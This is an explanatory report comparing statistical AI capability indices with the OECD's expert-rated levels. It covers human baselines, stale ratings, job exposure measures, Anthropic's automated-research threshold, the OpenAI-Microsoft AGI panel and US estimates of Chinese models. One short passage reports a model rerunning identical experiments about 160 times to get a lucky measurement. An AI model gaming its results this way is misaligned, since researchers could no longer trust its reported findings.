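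At the end of August 2026, the lab's researchers extended this work with a Bayesian version of the Epoch index. They collected human scores for nine tiers of people, from average humans to committees of experts, and treated each tier as another test-taker. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The researchers soon found that a single scale could not describe both people and many AI models. Most people score near 100% on visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI and close to chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many AI models do the opposite. A single scale can't represent this pattern because whoever has the higher capability must have the higher expected score on every benchmark.

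The researchers' one-number version leaves out eight benchmarks that people find easy. Leaving them out made the model fit, but it also removed much of the evidence in people's favour. A reader who saw only that version could conclude that AI had overtaken a group of people who still beat it on the omitted benchmarks.

### Four abilities instead of one

The researchers then switched to a multidimensional version of IRT, similar to Krumdick and colleagues' version, and scored each person or AI system on four abilities. Their version also allows for guessing, so the expected score on a multiple-choice test with four options can't fall below 25%. Because the model adds the abilities together, strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The researchers also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all the abilities it tests at once, but they couldn't get stable estimates from it.

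Even the additive version was unstable at first. The researchers had only 6% of the scores they would have had if every person and system had taken every test, or about six scores for each test-taker. Very different sets of abilities fitted these scores equally well, so the researchers added two assumptions:

- Experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at everything, and a committee is at least as good as its members.
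- Each new model in a family, such as Claude Opus, is probably better than the one before, especially after a long gap. The data can overrule this assumption.

With these assumptions, all ten runs of the program found the same four abilities. To name each ability, the researchers looked at the benchmarks that depended on it most.

| Ability | Typical benchmarks | The best AI in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
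| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, visual physics puzzles | Probably above average humans, but below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, tests of hazardous chemistry and biology | Above every human tier |
| Agentic capabilities | Freelance projects, software engineering | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy question answering | Older reading and common-sense tests | Unknown, because nobody had run these tests on the best systems |

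If recent trends continue, AI will reach the level of experts in fluid intelligence by spring 2027 and overtake committees of experts in agentic work by mid-2027. The four-ability model predicted held-out scores much more accurately than a one-ability model did. This supports using more than one scale when the comparison includes people, although a single number describes AI systems fairly well.

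### How firm are the human comparisons?

The result for science is the least convincing. The model places every AI system since 2023 above all the human tiers, including committees of experts. Experts scored 43% on the hazardous chemistry questions, compared with 81% for the best AI, which suggests that the test rewards remembering facts from across a whole field. The researchers accept that the ranking probably reflects breadth of recall more than the ability to do science.

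For agentic work, the human tiers are based on only a few measurements. Six of the ten runs gave the results in the table, but the other four put the human tiers much lower on this scale. In those four, AI was about to overtake every tier in agentic work but was still below average humans in fluid intelligence. Both sets of results fit the scores equally well, so the data can't show which is right.

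The assumption about model families also affects the forecasts. Unlike the ECI, the four-ability model is built on the assumption that newer systems are better, and by a larger margin when more time has passed. When a recent system has few scores, some of its apparent progress may therefore come from this assumption. The researchers reduced this problem by excluding poorly measured systems from their forecasts.

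Testing more people and more AI systems on the same tasks would remedy most of these weaknesses. The researchers give top priority to better human baselines, especially for agentic work.

### Are judgements about questions and people easier to check?

Anyone can read the triangle question and decide whether it belongs at level 3, without knowing anything about GPT-4o. The same rating can then help assess every AI system, and bad ratings will lead to bad predictions. The OECD panel's level for creativity can't be tested in this way.

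Zhou and colleagues' accurate predictions can't show that the steps between levels are equal, that level 4 means one person in 1,000, or that a 4 in social understanding is equivalent to a 4 in logic. The program they used considers only the order of the levels, so it would predict just as well if levels 1 to 5 were renumbered 1, 2, 10, 50 and 100.

Researchers disagree about whether to treat the same level as equivalent across abilities. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) uses similar rubrics but doesn't make that assumption, and it reports that intuition guided how levels were matched to shares of the population. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) tries to replace the rule of thumb by anchoring the levels to human populations. This combines the two approaches, since human results would then determine what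 the question levels mean.

Another team can also check human results by giving the same test to more people. Deciding whom to test is harder. "Average human" could mean a typical adult worldwide or a typical volunteer for online studies, and an expert might do much better with more time or reference books. A published score is useful only with a description of who took the test and under what conditions.

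A level defined by matching a human group can also be too low if that group does badly on the test. Skilled generalists scored 22% on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, where guessing would give 25%, so an AI system could match them without knowing any science. An employer would still have to decide how well a job needs to be done, much as an Angoff panel does, but people who do the job could make that decision without AI expertise.

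## How quickly does each method register a new model, and can outsiders check it?

The Epoch Capabilities Index can register a new AI model within days. Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, and Epoch AI had scored it at 174 by November 11. The OECD set its expert ratings in November 2024 and appears not to have published new ones since. Outsiders can also recalculate much of the index from public data. They cannot do this for the OECD's levels, although the OECD explains them in language a minister can follow. Both methods need tests that are hard enough for the newest models, and such tests are becoming scarce.

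### Two years without a new OECD rating

The OECD planned to develop a method in 2025 for updating its ratings and to make the first update at the start of 2026. Its staff would follow results on the benchmarks linked to the scales, look for new benchmarks, and check their conclusions with the OECD's network of AI researchers and psychologists.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | The experts settle the nine ratings |
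| April 2025 | OpenAI publishes its safety report on the reasoning model o3 |
| June 2025 | The OECD publishes the ratings |
| Early 2026 | Planned date of the first update |
| February 2026 | An OECD paper on AI in 2030 still uses the November 2024 ratings |
| May 2026 | The OECD publishes its AI Exposure Measure |
| Early December 2026 | Still no sign of updated ratings |

*Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*, a notice from the OECD team on the European Commission's Futurium website, lists keeping the indicators up to date as one of two priorities for 2026 and still describes them as a beta version. In June 2026, the project's web page, the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, presented the exposure measure but no new ratings.

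The OECD also planned a monthly survey of experts, starting in 2026, on abilities that public benchmarks don't test. There is no sign of results from this either. The OECD based the plan on the University of Chicago's panel of economists, which publishes each member's answers and confidence by name. If the OECD did the same, outsiders could finally measure how much its experts agree.

The OECD's expert ratings omitted some models from the start. The newest reasoning model the experts are known to have considered was an early version of OpenAI's o1, which they found too unreliable for level 3 in problem solving. The OECD deferred AI agents released in 2025 to its next edition.

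On the Epoch index, the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, so they gained roughly 8 points between the OECD's rating and its publication, and 28 in the two years to November 2026. For comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart. No formula converts these points into OECD levels, but it would be surprising if none of the nine levels had changed.

Expert panels can work faster than this. The ratings and discussion in the OECD's 2021 study of adult test questions took only a few weeks. Much of the delay in 2025 probably came from reviewing and publishing a new framework, which an update wouldn't have to repeat in full. A panel that met four times a year could keep its ratings reasonably current, if someone paid for it and its members were willing to return.

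### A first score can be quick but imprecise

Epoch AI recalculates its index periodically as new benchmark results come in. A model needs only four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify, so a value can appear two days after launch. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in mid-November, was among the top models in the index by early December.

The disadvantage is that a first value may depend on very few tests. Epoch AI's formulas make it possible to estimate how much this matters. If a benchmark's scores typically vary by $\sigma_b$ when the expected score is 50%, and its slope is $\alpha_b$, then a single score of about $\mu$ gives the model's capability with a standard error of roughly

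$$\frac{2\sigma_b}{\alpha_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}}$$

If $\sigma_b$ is 0.1, Epoch AI's starting guess for a typical benchmark, and the slope is 0.1, a single score of 50% gives an ECI estimate with a standard error of 4 points. Four such scores reduce the standard error to 2 points, which makes the 90% interval about ±3.3 points. The best models take about twelve weeks to gain 3.3 points. With sixteen scores, the interval shrinks to ±1.6 points.

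This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes are known exactly and that their errors are independent. It also ignores the bias if a developer publishes only its model's best results. More testing wouldn't correct that bias unless it included the tests the developer left out.

Later results can change a model's ECI value, which may be why GPT-6 Astra's rose from 166 to 169 by late October. Anyone quoting an ECI value from launch week should give its date and interval and expect it to change. An OECD level never changes between editions, so its stability is not evidence that it is still right.

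### Old ratings in new research

An old rating does more harm when other researchers treat it as current. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) sets out four scenarios, from a halt in AI progress to AI that matches or surpasses people in most or all abilities, and uses the OECD's nine scales to describe what AI could do in each.

The paper's evidence runs to October 2025 and includes gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad and at the world finals of a university programming contest. In another test, expert graders judged the leading model's work to be as good as or better than people's 47.6% of the time on well-specified digital tasks from 44 occupations. But the paper's baseline table still has the ratings from late 2024, with AI at level 2 in problem solving.

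Level 2 might still have been right in October 2025, because the scale's higher levels require more than mathematics and Hobbs and colleagues report that AI systems remained unreliable. But no panel had published a judgement of the new evidence. Although Hobbs and colleagues date the ratings clearly, a reader who compares their baseline with a 2030 scenario could mistake progress AI had already made in 2025 for progress still to come.

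### How the exposure measure works

The OECD's AI Exposure Measure, published in May 2026, relies on the ratings even more directly. It compares AI's level on each of the nine scales with the level an occupation requires, and combines the differences into an AI Capability Gap index. A small gap means AI is close to having the abilities the occupation needs. *The OECD AI exposure measure* is meant to help governments think about the next five to ten years.

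The paper compares occupations with "current" AI, which presumably means AI in November 2024, since the OECD had published no other ratings. If so, its information about AI was about 18 months old when it came out.

The measure covers about 900 occupations. InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but LPL’s chief economist sees potential* (2026) gives these averages for groups of them:

| Occupations | Gap index |
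|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 0.8 |
| Production | 2.0 |
| Food preparation and serving | 2.5 |
| Sales | 2.6 |
| Law | 5.8 |
| Teaching and related work | 5.8 |
| Community and social services | 6.4 |

Billing clerks, file clerks and data entry keyers are at or near zero. But according to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, the OECD presents the index as a measure of potential exposure, not a prediction of job losses, which also depend on costs, regulation and what society wants.

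Even where the gap is zero, an employer might have to combine several AI systems to do the job, because the OECD rated the best kind of AI for each ability. The necessary abilities may be spread across a chatbot, a planning program and a robot arm.

### One teaching task, before and after

An example shows the effect of a one-level change. The OECD's *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* tentatively estimates that adapting lessons to students' different needs and interests requires level 5 in language and social interaction and level 4 in problem solving. The table subtracts AI's levels from these requirements and adds up the differences, which may be simpler than the exposure measure's calculation.

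| Ability | Level required | AI in November 2024 | Gap | Gap if AI rises one level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Social interaction | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Problem solving | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Total** | | | **7** | **4** |

If AI gained one level in each ability, the total would fall from 7 to 4, or by 43%, even though teaching had not changed. Because the OECD uses whole levels, the total could stay the same for a year while AI improved, then fall by three points in a single update.

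Small disagreements among experts carry over in the same way. The OECD's level 3 rating for language was borderline. If the panel had chosen 2, the total for this task would have been 8, and the gap would also have been larger for every occupation that requires at least level 3 in language.

The total of 7 isn't comparable with the average of 5.8 for teaching and related work, because the total covers three abilities on a single demanding task, while the average covers all nine abilities across a group of occupations.

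A one-level change also makes a large difference to the published results. InvestmentNews reports that if AI gained a level in the cognitive abilities, high exposure would spread from clerical work to computing, mathematics, business and finance, and to parts of management and the life sciences. Whether AI has already gained that level matters a great deal to someone choosing a degree in 2026, but the measure can't show this until the OECD updates the ratings.

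An update would probably shrink some gaps more than others. Hobbs and colleagues report that AI has progressed more slowly in physical abilities than in purely cognitive ones, so the old ratings may still be about right for firefighters but too low for accountants. An update could therefore also change the order of the occupations.

Estimates of what occupations require are another source of error. In 2025, the OECD proposed asking people who know the jobs to judge a sample of occupations and tasks, then using AI and statistics to extend their judgements to the rest. An outsider checking one occupation's gap would need those judgements as well as the AI ratings.

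### What outsiders can check

The OECD and Epoch AI are both fairly open, but about different things.

| What an outsider might want to see | OECD levels | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the method | Published | Published, with the formula and program settings |
| A rule that turns evidence into a value | None | The formula |
| The evidence | Described for each ability | Benchmark scores in a public database |
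| The names of the people who judged | Published | No panel |
| Individual votes | Not published | No votes |
| Written reasons for each value | Published | None, because the value comes from the fit |
| The test questions | Depends on the benchmark | Depends on the benchmark |

Epoch AI describes its calculation in enough detail for a statistician to repeat it, including the range of values the program starts with, the software it uses and the checks a result has to pass. Two runs won't match exactly because the program draws random samples. But Epoch AI requires the equivalent of at least 400 independent samples for every estimate, which keeps the random error in a model's average below about a twentieth of its standard error. For a model with a standard error of 2 points, the random error is below about a tenth of a point.

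Other researchers have built on this work. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added human results to the index, and Zhu recalculated a similar scale without six suspect benchmarks to see how much they mattered. Nobody can run a comparable test on the OECD's ratings, such as removing two experts, because the experts' votes aren't public.

Developers supply many of the scores that go into an index, so an outsider could reproduce the index value exactly and still repeat a developer's mistake.

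The best way to check a score is to rerun the test, but many good tests have secret questions or answers so that developers can't train models on them. Private tests make up most of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. Anyone with the scores can redo the final sum, but outsiders have to trust the company to run the private tests properly. Making the questions public would let anyone check the results for a few months, until the questions leaked into training data and the results stopped meaning much.

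An independent auditor could reduce this conflict by reviewing the private questions and rerunning a sample of the tests. Burnell and colleagues propose something similar for their cognitive profiles. An auditor could also check the OECD experts' votes if the experts prefer not to have their names published with them.

### Why the index is hard to explain and the levels are hard to recalculate

If a minister asks why Fable 5.2 scores 174 and not 170, the accurate answer is that 174 is the average of thousands of sets of numbers that reproduce the scores of many models on many benchmarks. A statistician can confirm this, but the minister learns nothing from it about what Fable can do.

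If the minister asks why language models were at level 3 in language, the OECD has a much better answer. The models knew a great deal and worked in many languages, but reasoned poorly and made things up. The minister can compare this with the work of a translation office and ask sensible questions.

A statistician would have a harder time checking an expert panel's level, because the scale has no weights or cut scores. Publishing the votes would show how close the decision was, but outsiders still couldn't calculate the level themselves.

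A careful reader can check a panel's written reasons against its level definitions without any data or software. For example, the OECD counted language models' lack of continuous learning against them at level 3, although its scale requires continuous learning only at level 4. An index value doesn't come with reasons that can be checked this way.

Each organisation could borrow from the other with fairly little effort and no new method. Epoch AI could publish a short account with each major new value, listing the tests behind it, who ran them, and where the model did better or worse than expected from its overall score. The OECD could publish its experts' votes and state which benchmark results would persuade them to raise a level.

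### Both methods need harder tests

Faster updates won't help much if no benchmark is hard enough to measure the best models. The table shows how little we can learn from a nearly perfect score by applying the earlier formula to a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 and typical noise.

| Model's score | Standard error in ECI points | Tests needed to match one half-solved test |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 1 |
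| 80% | 5 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 7 | 3 |
| 95% | 9 | 5 |
| 99% | 20 | 25 |

A model with 25 scores of 99% is therefore measured no more precisely than one with a single score of 50%. Epoch AI requires at least four mid-range scores, so it doesn't publish values based only on scores near 100%. But if the best models score above 90% on nearly every benchmark, this rule excludes them from the index.

Expert panels have the same problem, since they rely largely on the same benchmarks. The OECD planned a workshop in 2026 to discuss which levels most needed new tests, but it didn't expect to start developing the tests until 2027. AI may reach level 4 on some scales before they are ready.

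METR described the shortage in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026). Among its newest tasks with checkable answers, public models succeed half the time on those that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. METR finds that this task length doubles about every 3.6 months.

Tests of that length take a lot of human labor because people have to do the tasks too, to show how long they take. If three people each did 50 tasks of 27 hours, they would need 4,050 hours in total, more than two years of full-time work for one person. At METR's rate of doubling, the tasks would have to be ten times as long a year later. Researchers could use fewer tasks or fewer people, but the results would be less precise.

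Long tasks are also harder to mark. A program can check the answer to a maths problem, but someone has to judge whether a business plan or a research report is good. Tests of realistic work therefore need human graders, or AI models that imitate them, and the graders' disagreements affect the index. An outsider would need the individual grades to check such a score, just as they would need the votes to check an OECD level.

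## What happens when a decision depends on the level?

In April 2026, Anthropic's index showed its models improving faster than before, but the company relied mainly on staff judgement to decide that its new model was below a danger threshold. OpenAI and Microsoft agreed in 2025 that an expert panel would verify whether OpenAI had built AGI, but six months later they stopped tying payments to AGI. The US government used item response theory (IRT) to estimate that a leading Chinese model was eight months behind the best American ones, although the developer's results suggested a gap of two months.

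### Could Claude replace an entry-level researcher?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, including one for AI that automates research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically sped up AI progress, for example by doubling the pace. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's risks and abilities, describes the danger as a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.

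Anthropic used to rule this out by showing that its models failed a set of research tasks. Recent models do too well on those tasks for that to work, so the company also asks its staff.

In February 2026, Anthropic reported a survey of 16 employees about Claude Opus 4.6. The key question was whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Five people chose an answer other than "unlikely". The company contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It concluded that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold.

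METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticises the survey. The lowest probability employees could choose was "unlikely", which meant anything under 50%, so even a unanimous result would have been compatible with a 40% chance. That is far too high to conclude that the risk is very low. Anthropic told employees in the survey's introduction that their answers would help rule the threshold in or out, and a heading above the key question referred to abilities "we don't expect to see". Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk. In its original review, METR (2026) added that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no.

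METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and because, after months of public use, there were no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. Without that outside evidence, METR would probably have disagreed.

Anthropic surveyed 18 employees about Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the surrounding software. Anthropic suspected that follow-up conversations would have lowered these numbers, but didn't hold any.

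Before any follow-up, five of 16 people took the possibility seriously for Opus 4.6, and about five of 18 did so for Mythos Preview, a much stronger model. With so few people, the lack of an increase could be chance. Employees may also expect more of a "replacement" as they get used to better models.

### Signs of faster progress in Anthropic's index

Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic used a statistical index to look for acceleration. Anthropic added its own unpublished results to the Epoch Capabilities Index and calls the new version the Anthropic ECI. The fit covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Outsiders therefore can't reproduce the values or compare them directly with Epoch AI's.

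Anthropic used much the same two-line test as Ho and colleagues, but tried three breakpoints, the points where the second line replaces the first. The later slope was 1.86 to 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on the breakpoint. Ho and colleagues set their threshold at 2, so the same data would pass their test at one breakpoint and fail it at another.

The lines are based on only a few models, and Mythos Preview's score is uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it. Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks the greatest source of uncertainty.

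The company uses the index mainly to rule acceleration out. If its models aren't improving faster, AI can't be doing much to speed up their development. If they are, someone has to find out why. Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled the pace:

- In interviews, the people responsible for the advances said that they had made them without significant help from AI.
- The slope reflects how Anthropic built Mythos Preview, not what Mythos Preview will contribute to later models.
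- Employees reported large gains in productivity, but not large enough to double overall progress.
- Early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions turned out to be exaggerated.

The interviews are the most direct evidence but also the hardest to check. Anthropic gave outside reviewers more detail but withheld it from the public because the research is sensitive. The point about timing is correct, but it also shows a weakness of the index as a warning system. If Mythos Preview does speed up research, the effect will appear only in the scores of later models, after Anthropic has built them.

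Anthropic based its decision mainly on its experience of using Mythos Preview every day, rather than on the survey or the index. From that experience, its Responsible Scaling Officer judged that the model was not close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. To illustrate its weaknesses, the company described a session in which the model ran about 160 extra experiments, mostly repeating identical code to get a lucky measurement. Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

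### How much would a fourfold speed-up matter?

Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. The effect on AI progress depends on how much progress is limited by other things, such as computing power for experiments. A simple formula is

$$P = u^{\varepsilon}$$

where $u$ is how many times more productive researchers become, $P$ is how many times faster AI progresses, and $\varepsilon$ is the elasticity of progress to researchers' output.

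The system card doesn't give a value for $\varepsilon$, but it states that doubling progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one staff reported, or about 40-fold. This implies an elasticity of 0.19. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that a true fourfold acceleration of researchers' work would make progress 1.75 times as fast, which implies an elasticity of 0.40.

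| | Elasticity | Pace of progress with a fourfold gain | Gain needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied by Anthropic's statement | 0.19 | 1.3 times | 40-fold |
| Implied by Redwood Research's estimate | 0.40 | 1.75 times | 5.6-fold |

If Redwood Research is right about the elasticity, Anthropic was much closer to its threshold than it thought, unless employees overestimated their gains, which Redwood Research thinks they probably did. A survey by METR (2026) also found signs that the highest estimates of such gains are exaggerated. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew people had misjudged these gains before.

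Anthropic's employees may therefore have made the model look more dangerous by overestimating their productivity, while the wording of the replacement question could have made it look less dangerous.

### Should employees rate their own company's model?

Anthropic's employees have a conflict of interest, because finding that a model crosses the threshold creates more work for their employer and could delay its plans. Some may also overrate the model out of pride or concern about its dangers.

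The best argument for asking the developer's own staff is that they know the model best. They use it for real research, while outside testers often have little time with it. One outside evaluation of Mythos Preview's research skills was too short for many of the necessary experiments.

This argument works well for what a model can do now, but less well for what it could do after three months of improvements, which was the survey's key question. METR doubts that employees can judge this accurately for a model they haven't used much.

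If Anthropic wrongly decides that a model is below the threshold, it could miss the start of the feedback loop the threshold is meant to catch. Wrongly placing a model above the threshold means spending time on unnecessary precautions and more comprehensive risk reports. The first error could be far more harmful, so a survey that can't distinguish a 1% chance from a 40% chance is a poor basis for the decision.

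METR could challenge the result because Anthropic shared unpublished evidence with it. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of METR's review, but allowed it to be published without redactions. In future, METR wants to limit this right to removing sensitive information.

Following the index alone might have changed the decision, because progress had more than doubled at some breakpoints. But that would have meant attributing to AI an acceleration that the people involved said came from human research. According to a summary by jc-aiwiki, the later Mythos 5 scored on the long-run trend line rather than above it, which is some evidence that no feedback loop had begun. In the Mythos 5.1 system card, Anthropic again found no sustained doubling caused by AI and no model close to replacing its researchers.

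Companies can also change the threshold itself. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 report, notes that the company has reworded its thresholds in more detail. Zvi expects AI companies to change a threshold if a model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless.

### A panel to verify AGI

Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and licensed its "pre-AGI" technology, so both companies needed to know when AGI had arrived. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, which is too vague for a contract. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, cites a news report that a 2023 agreement instead defined AGI as the point when OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum owed to its early investors. This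 test still required judgement, because the systems only had to be capable of generating the profits, not to have generated them already.

Under a new agreement in October 2025, OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration (OpenAI, 2025). The table shows what depended on the panel's decision and what OpenAI announced the following April (OpenAI, 2026).

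| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Continue until the panel verifies AGI | Continue through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Last until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | Not mentioned |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products | Last through 2032, even after AGI | Last through 2032, but are no longer exclusive |

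The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* points out that the companies didn't disclose who would be on the panel or what criteria it would use. These choices could have decided the verdict. In the same month, Hendrycks and colleagues put GPT-5 at more than halfway to AGI on a scale of ten abilities. A panel that looked only at office work might have given little weight to several of those abilities.

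If the panel had wrongly verified AGI, Microsoft would have lost revenue and research rights too early. If it had wrongly refused, OpenAI would have kept paying and sharing its methods for too long. OpenAI therefore benefited from an early declaration and Microsoft from delay, a conflict that the article *OpenAI has an AGI problem* notes in their earlier arrangement. Microsoft's roughly 27% stake in OpenAI reduced the conflict but didn't remove it.

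An independent panel was better than letting OpenAI decide alone. But without a published list of members or criteria, outsiders couldn't have judged how independent the panel was, and the October announcement describes no way to appeal.

In February 2026, the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for verifying it had not changed. Two months later, their amended agreement made the payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention the panel, and Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead. There is no sign that the panel ever judged a system.

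A cut score on a statistical index would have made the verdict easier to check, but it would also have given OpenAI a large financial incentive to train its models for the chosen benchmarks. The Decoder reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had already dismissed self-declared AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". The companies instead chose a date and a spending cap, which don't require anyone to measure AI.

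### Is DeepSeek two months behind or eight?

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026) concluded that V4 was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results put V4 on a par with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

CAISI fitted an IRT model to 35 AI models' results on 16 benchmarks. Unlike Epoch AI, it used results on individual questions where possible. It also used a simpler formula, in which questions differ only in difficulty. It weighted five subjects equally. On its scale, each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten.

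| Test | DeepSeek V4 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Science problems (FrontierScience) | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
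| Three maths contests, average | 96% | 94% | 98% |
| **IRT estimate** | **800 ± 28** | **999 ± 27** | **1260 ± 28** |

The 460-point gap between V4 and GPT-5.5 means that GPT-5.5 has about 14 times V4's odds of success on any task. If GPT-5.5 has a 90% chance of completing a task, V4 has about a 39% chance.

CAISI and DeepSeek disagree mostly because they chose different tests. V4 roughly matched Opus 4.6 in science and maths but was far behind on hacking, PortBench and the puzzles. CAISI kept PortBench private and used a version of the puzzles that isn't public, so V4 is unlikely to have trained on either. That is a good reason to trust CAISI's overall estimate more than DeepSeek's. But DeepSeek's comparison might be more useful to someone who wants a model for science and maths.

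CAISI's 95% intervals, about 28 points either way, don't account for the choice of tests. V4 scored 199 points below Opus 4.6 on CAISI's tests and about level with it on DeepSeek's, so using different tests changed the result by far more than the published margin of error.

The statistical method itself adds some uncertainty. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that standard IRT tools were designed for human exams, whereas AI benchmarks have fewer test-takers and far more questions. CAISI had only 35 models, while SWE-Bench Verified alone has 489 problems.

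### How a small change in scores can become months

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) matches GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, to GPT-5.2, from December 2025. V4's match was GPT-5, which is four months older. Yet on the eight tests for which CAISI gives results for both Chinese models, GLM-5.2 scored only about 1.5 percentage points higher than V4 on average, and most of that difference came from hacking.

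One reason may be that CAISI changed its tests. The new fit used 15 benchmarks and left out the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, on which V4 had done badly. Readers who compare the two reports could therefore mistake a change in the tests for Chinese progress.

Z.ai claimed that the coding ability of its model GLM-5.2 was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Anyone can download V4 and GLM-5.2 to repeat the public tests, but only CAISI can supply the PortBench tasks. CAISI also works for a government that is competing with China, so it has an apparent conflict of interest. It reduced the risk of bias by choosing its benchmarks before seeing V4's results and by reproducing some of the developers' scores.

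If CAISI overstates the gap, officials may think they have more time than they do to respond to Chinese AI. If it understates the gap, officials may rush into costly restrictions, and companies may trust Chinese models with work the models can't do. A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) gives near-frontier performance as one reason American companies use Chinese models, and recommends building an American alternative. CAISI's two reports don't tie any policy to a particular gap, so officials have to decide how much an eight-month lag matters.

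An expert panel using the OECD's levels might not have found any gap. At the recent pace, eight months of progress is about 9 ECI points, and the OECD's levels are so broad that V4 and the best American models could easily be at the same level on most scales.

In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates like CAISI's, but that Kimi K3 suggested America's lead was disappearing. Kimi K3 ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 in the text ranking by Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two AI answers.

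Government testers found a much larger gap in hacking. In UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The testers' IRT estimate of Kimi's hacking ability had an unusually wide interval because it came from one benchmark of 41 tasks. An official worried about cyberattacks should give these results more weight than Arena's votes, but the votes may better predict whether American companies will lose customers.
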